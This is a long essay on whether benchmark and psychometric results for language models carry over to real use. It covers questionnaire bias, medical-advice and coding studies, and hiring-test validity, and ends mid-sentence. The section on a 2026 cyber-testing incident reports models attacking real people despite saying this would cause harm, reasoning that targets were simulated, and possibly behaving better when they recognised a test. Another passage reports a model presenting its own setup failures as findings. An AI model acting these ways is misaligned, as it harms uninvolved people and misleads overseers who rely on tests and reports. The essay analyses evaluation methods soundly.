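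People have given human tests to non-humans before. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells one case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 1904 an official German study concluded that a horse called Clever Hans, who tapped out answers with his hoof, could do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood where Hans could not see his face. The sums would have been a reasonable test for a schoolchild, but Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

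### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance, which Hussey and Hughes tested across age and gender, also matters for comparing people with models. A test has it if, at equal levels of the attribute, the distribution of scores does not depend on the group:

f(X | attribute, group) = f(X | attribute)

Here X is the score and f is its distribution. The groups may still have different averages, for example if one is more anxious than the other.

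Suppose an anxiety questionnaire has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Eight express worry, such as "I worry about things", and two express calm, such as "I keep my cool". The scorer reverses the answers to the two calm statements, so a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all ten. A fairly anxious person answers 4 to the worry statements and 2 to the calm ones, so their score is 4.

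Now suppose a language model answers 4 to everything. Its score is

(8 × 4 + 2 × 2) ÷ 10 = 3.6

so it looks mildly anxious. If the questionnaire had two worried statements and eight calm ones, the same answers would give 2.4, and the model would look calm. The anxious person would score 4 on both versions. The model agrees equally with worrying and with keeping cool, so its answers are no evidence that it is on either side of the midpoint. A person at the midpoint would score 3 on both versions. The questionnaire may therefore be valid for people and still give a misleading score for this model.

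Researchers test for invariance with a statistical model of the answers, such as

answer = a + λ × attribute + noise

The number λ, called a loading, measures how strongly the answer depends on the attribute, and a is the baseline. Researchers estimate both numbers in each group and compare them across groups. If the loadings match but the baselines differ, it may still make sense to compare how the attribute relates to other things in each group, but not to compare the groups' averages.

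The definition also assumes that both groups have the attribute. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a language model a personality test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead.

### Personality questionnaires

Real models often do answer somewhat like the one in the example. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire on five personality traits and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, they averaged each respondent's raw answers separately for statements worded toward the trait and statements worded against it. On neuroticism, which includes anxiety, the two averages had a correlation of −0.82 among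 people, who mostly agreed less with calm statements if they agreed more with worried ones. Among models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with worried statements also tended to agree more with calm ones.

A trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while a general lean towards one end of the scale moves them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between them, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from this lean is

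(1 + ρ) ÷ 2

For neuroticism, this share was 9 percent among people and 84 percent among models. Across the five traits, it ranged from 9 to 16 percent for people and from 81 to 90 percent for models. The share would also be high if all the models had the same strong personality, since they would then differ only in their lean, but their estimated traits were mostly near the midpoint.

The lean also made poor questionnaires look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, including choices between lotteries. When nearly all the questions were scored in the same direction, the models' answers were very consistent, with a coefficient alpha of 0.85 to 0.96. When about half were scored in each direction, consistency fell to roughly zero. Alpha was therefore highest for the questionnaires least able to separate a trait from a habit of agreeing, and reporting alpha alone would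 hide this.

These figures mostly describe small models, because 46 of the 56 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The ten proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude Opus, leaned about half as much on average. On two of the five traits, their typical lean was no larger than a typical person's. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, and the lean may have shrunk further. But another distortion may grow as models become more capable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models shift towards socially desirable answers as they see more of a questionnaire, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, and that the shift is larger in more capable models.

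Researchers have also checked whether answers that correlate in people correlate in language models. One item on a personality questionnaire asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in answers (0.60²). Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times and got a loading of 0.25, or about 6 percent.

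That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the five traits describe how people differ from each other, and one person who took the questionnaire a hundred times might not reproduce them either. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 questions, so Sühr and colleagues had to leave those out. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute. The version of GPT-4 they tested is also from 2023.

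Comparing many models avoids this problem. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) tested 50 models with 45 human questionnaires and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation between models. The dimension might reflect similarities in how companies train their models, or partly a lean like the one Meyer and colleagues found. Either way, it would be risky to treat the scores as measures of 45 separate human traits.

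### Potemkin understanding

Tests of ability may not be safer, even though a correct answer is correct whoever gives it, because teachers usually want to know more than whether a student can answer the questions on the exam. For example, if a student explains that a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, the teacher will assume that the student can also recognize one.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a few questions can test whether a person understands a concept. There are countless possible ways to misunderstand a haiku, but people make only a few of these mistakes, and make them consistently. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and write the wrong poems. A small set of well-chosen questions, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone, can therefore catch every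 misunderstanding that people actually have. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept.

They conclude that human exams are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. This is slightly too strong. A model might have misunderstandings that no person has had, and the exam would still work if each of them led to a wrong answer. Teachers know from long experience which misunderstandings students have, but researchers still have to find out which ones models have.

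Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94.2 percent of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40 percent of the time when producing an example and 40 percent of the time when editing one. When judging whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time (reported as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing). In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

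The experiment had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but some of the tasks were hard. One was to spot psychological biases in Reddit posts, and the researchers hired behavioural scientists to supply the correct answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might do badly at this task.

A definition may also be a poor keystone, since students can memorize definitions too. In response, the researchers ran an analysis that also required a model to judge several examples correctly to pass. This only modestly raised its chance of getting all ten further examples right. But that standard is strict, since a model with 90 percent accuracy would meet it only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

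Newer models have since superseded all seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these failure rates are not evidence about current models. The argument about what an exam can certify does not depend on these rates.

Mitchell's group compared models with people on puzzles that require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Each rule involved a simple concept, such as inside and outside. The researchers asked for the rule as well as the answer. When people got the answer right, they stated the intended rule about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for three models, including OpenAI's o3. In the other cases, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples without using the intended concept. This evidence is indirect, because a model may not have used the rule it states, and o3 is now an old model. But it suggests that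 the same puzzle score can be better evidence that a person has the concept than that a model does.

### New tests or a human theory

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. Test makers choose and weight their questions according to how a particular population answers them, so the weights may be wrong for anything outside that population. The theory behind a test also comes from observing people. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for models, and models may differ from each other in ways that people do not. Researchers could do experiments on models that they could never do on people, such as changing what a model learned and seeing whether the score changes as their theory predicts.

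In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet gave another reason for creating new tests. Developers can work out a general solution to the tasks in a human intelligence test and write it into a program. He wanted to use psychologists' knowledge of test design to build new tests for AI.

Tests designed for language models need validating too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* reports a gap between 25 models' self-reports on one such questionnaire and their behavior. Sühr and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but many are variants of the same few, and developers may replace them before anyone finishes validating a test.

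Freiesleben would instead take his network of expected relations from a theory of human abilities and revise it as scores come in. He proposes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence, broad abilities in the middle, such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed, and a general factor, *g*, at the top. This factor represents the tendency of people who do well on some of the broad abilities to do well on the others. In his illustration, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

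One of his reasons is that the theory is mature and well supported by evidence, so researchers would not have to invent a network. The other is that people who hear that a model is good at "reasoning" will expect from it what they would expect from a person who reasons well. Starting from the human theory keeps the technical meaning of the word close to how they will understand it.

The theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that its relations may not hold in systems as different from people as language models. He cites studies in which language models did extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, opposes applying the theory to language models at all. He points out that their performance improves predictably with their size, and that nothing similar is true of people.

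Kearns describes the one direct attempt, a 2024 study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac sorted benchmark tasks into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and tested whether the scores of 591 models fitted that structure. They could not get an acceptable fit. The scores instead fitted a structure with one general factor and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with subject knowledge. This result counts against using the theory unrevised, which Freiesleben does not propose. It is weak evidence about the theory itself, because the benchmarks were not built to measure the abilities it describes and the models were open ones from a March 2024 leaderboard.

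A more serious problem is that revising the network undermines the second reason for starting with it. Freiesleben says that revising the network changes what "reasoning" means. If researchers keep adjusting the network until it fits language models, the word may no longer mean what the public thinks it means. The two sides are closer here than they seem, since Sühr and colleagues also say that a claim about "machine intelligence" has to make sense within the networks psychologists have established for people. A sensible rule would be to keep the human word only while the important relations found in people also hold in language models, and otherwise to choose a new one. Under this rule, the human theory is useful mainly as a source of predictions that could fail.

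### A general factor or model size

One of the theory's predictions does hold for language models: scores on very different benchmarks rise together, as Desai and colleagues also found in their audit. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026, so his is the most current of these studies. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average of 0.79. (A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort.)

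Ilić and Gignac called their general factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns thinks it is mostly a proxy for model size. He analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. One factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks had in common, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it.

A simple formula shows how much size could explain. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of r with each other, and each has a correlation of s with size. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the benchmarks would be

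(r − s²) ÷ (1 − s²)

If r is 0.8 and s is 0.7, this is about 0.61. For size to explain the whole correlation, s would have to be about 0.89. In Kearns's data, size explained between 12 and 52 percent of the variation in scores on each task, which corresponds to an s of at most about 0.72. When he removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the correlation but much of it remains.

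Kearns mainly argues that the dominant factor disappears in a better model. He included size and also transformed the scores, so that a gain from 95 to 97 percent counted for more than one from 50 to 52. The two largest factors then accounted for 41 and 36 percent of the common variation. But with the transformation and without size, they accounted for 41 and 37 percent. The transformation alone was enough to split the factor, so the split is no evidence that the factor was size. His model also predicted scores on tasks not used to fit it somewhat better than an older method did, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The leaderboard he used closed in March 2025, partly because its benchmarks did not test the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models.

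Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. This drop of 14.9 points was just below the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and its 95 percent interval ran from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. The data are therefore compatible with date explaining much of the factor's dominance or none of it.

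The general ability could be real even if it correlated perfectly with size or date, because larger and newer models may do better on many benchmarks by being more capable in general. Among children aged five to fifteen, for example, scores in arithmetic, reading and history all rise with age. Age explains much of why the scores are correlated, but older children really are better at arithmetic. Zhu similarly argues that removing the effect of date also removes real progress. However, the correlations alone are not enough to distinguish a general ability from other things that larger and newer models share, such as more training on tasks that resemble benchmarks.

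This dispute matters less for predicting one benchmark score from others. A model's average score on the other benchmarks predicted 77 percent of the variation in its scores on four that imitate professional or agentic work. Three factors predicted 81 percent with the statistical methods that fitted best, but the average predicted better with other methods. Someone who knows how a model did on eleven of these benchmarks can therefore make a good guess about the twelfth, at least if the model resembles those in the sample.

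That guess is less reliable when a developer has trained a model for one subject, because a pattern across many models may not hold when someone changes one of them. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used benchmark of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If extra legal training raised a model's accuracy in law by ten percentage points and lowered it in chemistry by ten, the model would gain about 176 correct answers and lose about 30, so its overall score would rise.

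## Benchmark results compared with results in use

The most direct way to find out how well a benchmark score carries over to another setting is to measure the same models in both. An early example used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that computer-vision models sort into 1,000 categories. By 2019, engineers had competed on the same test photographs for years and might have been tuning their models to them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested models on new sets of photographs, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. On the set that best matched the original, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking changed little.

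On an easier version, the researchers used only photographs that at least 70 percent of the people they asked had matched to the label. The eleven best models lost just 0.5 to 0.8 points on it, and none moved by more than one place. (These figures count an answer as right if the correct label is among a model's five guesses. That is a more lenient rule, so the choice of photographs explains only part of the smaller drop.)

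The scores therefore depended on fine details of how people had picked the photographs, while the ranking of the models mostly did not. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe ImageNet as a signal that engineers use to track progress in methods, and for that purpose the ranking matters most. Someone who used the scores to estimate how many holiday photos a model would mislabel could have been badly wrong. The retest also differed very little from the original test, since the categories and the scoring stayed the same.

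### Medical advice

Language models do well on medical licensing exams, so some health services have considered them as a first point of contact for patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomized study of whether such models help people decide what to do about their symptoms.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each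 participant got one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better at choosing a course of action than people without one, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high without a chatbot, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 percent of the others did.

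Bean and colleagues could see from the conversations where information was lost. A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 percent of them, compared with 95 percent when the models worked alone. One reason was that people left out symptoms or other necessary information. This happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

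Even after a model had mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of the participants included one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 percent were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7 percent were right, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

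To test whether a benchmark would have predicted this, the researchers took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on licensing exams. The models usually reached the 60 percent that a human candidate needs to pass, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right.

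The researchers then replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient, a cheaper test that seems realistic. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people. Their results were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Where simulated patients using GPT-4o did 10 points better at choosing a course of action, real people did only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated patients' results and those of real people.

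This is strong evidence that a test of medical knowledge does not measure how much a model helps the public. It is weaker evidence on whether exam scores help in choosing between models, because the study included only three and mostly compared scenarios. Exam scores might still separate a very good model from a very bad one. The participants also read about symptoms rather than having them, and all three models date from 2024 or earlier. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using them would do better. A model that asked questions as a doctor does might get much of the information that participants left out.

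### Software

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch. An automated grader then runs tests on the patched code. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, reads the patch and either merges it or asks for changes.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by five models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved only 68 percent of the human-written patches, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A model with a 34 percent approval rate would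 get an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score on average, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, neither of which the tests check. They rejected others because the patch did not solve the problem or broke other code. Those patches also fail the benchmark's own standard, but the tests did not detect it. So the gap comes partly from the maintainers' stricter standard and partly from tests that measured the original standard badly.

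The gap also differed between models. It averaged 24.2 points for all five and 20.6 for the four made by Anthropic. If each model counts equally in these averages, the gap for the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5, was nearly 39 points. METR found that GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so anyone who compared them by test results alone would have overrated GPT-5.

These results don't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Approval rates appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but among the leading models the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of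 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. These tasks were much larger, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study. In 2025 METR also reported that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when leading models could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments makes this slowdown a little less surprising, because someone has to find and fix what the tests missed.

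According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure to the problems makes scores too high, while rejecting correct solutions makes them too low. OpenAI explains that the tests can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one specific change, not to recognize every acceptable solution. For example, a test might require an error message to match the original programmer's exact wording.

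Others had found fewer faults. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed. When METR asked maintainers about patches that had failed the tests, they would have accepted one for only 1 of 27 problems. But even a small share of flawed tasks matters once models are good. If 8 percent of the 500 tasks are impossible to pass fairly, those 40 tasks account for at most 16 percent of the failures of a model that fails 250. They could account for 80 percent of the failures of a model that fails 50, in which case its failures would be a poor measure of its programming ability.

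A newer benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0*, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. The coding company Cognition launched it in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the highest in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November. This score can't be compared with one on SWE-bench Verified, because the tasks and the standard differ. The FrontierCode score is closer to what a software team wants to know, provided that the grading matches what real maintainers would decide.

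### Research and office work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded the results against a rubric of what they would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 percent of the rubric on average.

The two models were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. In this case, models with similar index scores did similarly well at work.

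The next pair of models again roughly tied at the top of the index, but their scores on the work tasks differed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on these tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Even the earlier pair had different strengths despite their similar scores. GPT-6 Astra was ahead on mathematics but behind on software engineering, by 164 to 167.

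Fable 5.2 is not necessarily better at real work in general, because "real work", like "democracy", can reasonably be defined in different ways, and the definition can change how the same models rank. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, which they had built with 14 specialist suppliers. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they considered it bad at software engineering. They chose fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, while Epoch AI used tasks that its staff happened to do in their own work.

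A rubric score of 65 percent also does not mean that a model can do 65 percent of the job. Hong and colleagues say that if an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, they would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who relied on the report would have been misled even if most of it was sound.

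A model can meet most rubric items and still rarely meet all of them on a single task. Suppose a task has 20 items and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 82 percent per item, it meets all 20 only about 2 percent of the time. At 95 percent it does so 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. Real rubric items are not independent, but the pattern suggests that a model's usefulness without supervision could rise quickly after a long period in which its rubric score improved but people still had to fix all its work.

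In November, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Before the October report, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task that models learn to do, models will always fall short on the tasks that remain. The chart task is a small example of test performance carrying over to daily work.

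Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason to trust the hand grading more than grading by an AI model.

### What a model answers and how it acts

Some tests of a model's conduct consist of questions about whether an action would be wrong. Such a test helps predict behaviour only if the answers match what the model does when it has a task to finish. The questions and the task then both measure the same disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances.

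An incident in July 2026 led researchers to compare benchmark results with results in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), models took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test, but caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 runs for its model Claude Mythos 5. Because safeguards were off, this rate does not estimate how often the model would do the same for an ordinary customer.

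Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

One explanation is that the question measures, perhaps well, whether the model can recognize harm. The answers would then be poor evidence about whether the model will avoid causing harm, because a model that recognizes harm may still cause it, just as a driver who can state the speed limit may still break it.

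Another explanation is that the model made different assumptions in the two situations. While working on the task, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If it took the direct question to be about real people, its answer and its actions do not strictly contradict each other. The answer is still no better as a prediction, because the people in July were real and the model acted against them anyway.

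The same assumption makes it harder to apply results from simulated tests to real use. Let w be how often a model suspects that it is in a test, p the rate at which it misbehaves when it does, and q the rate when it does not:

rate of misbehaviour = w × p + (1 − w) × q

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the tasks it classifies as possible tests and in 20 percent of other tasks. If it classifies 80 percent of simulations but only 10 percent of real tasks as possible tests, it will misbehave in 5.6 percent of simulations and 18.2 percent of real tasks. If the two rates of misbehavior are reversed, because the model treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences, it will misbehave in 16.4 percent of simulations and 3.8 percent of real tasks. So a test that a model can recognize may make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

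Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. The improvement should largely carry over to real tasks if it came from training, but it may not if the models behaved better because they recognized the test.

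Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. That seems right for Mythos 5, because it also reasoned that nothing was real during the original incident, and it was wrong. The recommendation is less clearly right for a model that can reliably tell simulations from reality.

### Mathematics

Some models with high benchmark scores have also produced impressive results in use, most clearly in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for AI models. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd reports that models reached 94 percent on it by September 2026. He had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark,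 and has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems.

In October 2026 OpenAI also posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent, far below the scores on FrontierMath. But these were open problems, and a mathematician who made progress on one in eleven of them would be extraordinary. The ability to do difficult mathematics clearly carried over to the new setting, even though the percentage did not.

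Two features of mathematics probably help benchmark results carry over to research. A mathematical problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a model does not have to get missing facts from someone else, as it would from a patient. The standard of success also changes little between a benchmark and research, because a proof's validity does not depend on who reviews it. Software maintainers, by contrast, may disagree about whether a patch is good enough.

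Still, the standards differ, because FrontierMath mainly checks final answers, while a mathematician also needs a valid argument. Proof checkers such as Lean help greatly with this, since a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean's formal language. About 45 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

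Proof checking covers the whole claim, even when the claim is about all whole numbers. The automated tests in SWE-bench Verified try a program on only some inputs, so a program that passes them may still fail on others.

Nobody needs a FrontierMath score to judge whether a new theorem is true, because the proof is the evidence. A wrong attempt uses some computing time, but people can discard it. A 9 percent success rate is therefore very useful in mathematics, but it would be useless for a chatbot that advises patients who can't tell which answers are right. The model also can't have memorized solutions to the open problems, because nobody had published any.

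Even after a computer has checked a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind, and a computer can't decide whether the theorem was worth proving. AI's success in mathematics may also not extend far beyond it. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, as Lee notes, but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, though that field shares much of its method with mathematics.

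It is also not certain that FrontierMath in particular predicted the success. Scores on most benchmarks rise together, so a good test of programming or science might have predicted it nearly as well. To find out, researchers would have to give many models the same open problems and see which benchmark best predicts the results.

### Changes of task, user and standard

When a good result on a benchmark does not carry over, the reason may be that the model has a different task, that different people are using it, or that someone is judging its work by a different standard. Some of the comparisons separate these changes much better than others:

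| Comparison | Task | User | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet retest | new photographs | no change | no change |
| Bean and colleagues | same scenarios | members of the public added | no change |
| METR | same patches | no change | maintainers instead of tests |
| Hong | office and research work | no change | what an employer expects |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | acting instead of answering | no change | no change |

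METR's comparison is the cleanest because the maintainers reviewed the same patches that the tests had graded, so only the judging can explain the gap. In the medical study, the scenarios and scoring stayed the same, but adding a person also changed what the model was told. Some of the apparent user failure therefore arose because the model had a harder task, working from an incomplete description. In Hong's comparison between the index and office work, both the tasks and the standard changed, so it can't show which produced the 17-point difference.

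These changes also affect rankings differently. New photographs made ImageNet harder for every model by a similar amount, so their order stayed the same. Maintainers cared about code quality, on which the models differed widely, and GPT-5 dropped far more than the others. A ranking is likely to hold in a new setting if the change affects all the models about equally, and likely to change if success now depends on something that the benchmark didn't measure and that some models do much better than others.

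## What would justify carrying a result to a new use

Employers have faced this question about hiring tests for a century. Suppose an insurance company finds that an arithmetic test predicts which of its clerks will do well. A bank that also hires clerks could rely on the insurer's study or run its own, which would cost more and take longer.

### Does every job need its own study?

From about 1925 into the 1970s, most psychologists who studied hiring would have told the bank to run its own study. They measured a test's validity by the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. These correlations differed from study to study in both size and statistical significance (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011). Psychologists inferred that validity depended on features of each workplace that nobody had yet identified, a view known as situational specificity.

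In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation could be due to chance. Suppose the test has a true correlation of 0.25 with performance in every workplace, and each employer studies 70 workers. The standard error of a correlation r in a sample of n people is roughly

(1 − r²) ÷ √(n − 1)

which is 0.11 here. About 95 percent of the studies would find a correlation between 0.03 and 0.47, and only about 55 percent would find a statistically significant one. Nearly half the employers might conclude that the test did not work for them, though it worked equally well everywhere. Schmidt (1993) adds that a small local study therefore can't accurately measure validity even in its own setting. The bank's own result might tell it less about its clerks than the average of everyone else's results.

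To estimate how much validity really varies, Schmidt and Hunter subtracted the variation that chance would produce. If the observed correlations have a standard deviation of 0.14, their variance is 0.0196. Chance accounts for 0.0127 of this, which leaves 0.0069, or a standard deviation of about 0.08. With an average of 0.25, validity would be above 0.14 in roughly 90 percent of workplaces. If 0.14 is high enough to justify using the test, the bank can adopt it without a study of its own. Psychologists call this validity generalization.

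This defence of transfer differs from the one in Cartwright's footnote. Nobody has to show that the bank resembles the insurer, because the record covers many workplaces that differed in unknown ways, and those differences mattered little. But the bank still has to be like the workplaces in the record. If the bank's applicants could buy the answers online, the record would be weak evidence about the bank. A similar record for AI benchmarks would need many studies that each compare benchmark scores with results in one use, and researchers have done only a few so far.

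### From 0.51 to 0.31

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of 85 years of research put the validity of cognitive ability tests at about 0.51, according to Plum's *Schmidt & Hunter (1998) Meta-Analysis Explained*. That was a corrected figure. Supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of performance, which weakens any correlation with them. Researchers also know the performance only of people who got the job. If an employer hired only high scorers, its workers' scores vary little, and the correlation among them is weaker than it would be among all applicants. The usual correction for this second problem, called range restriction, is

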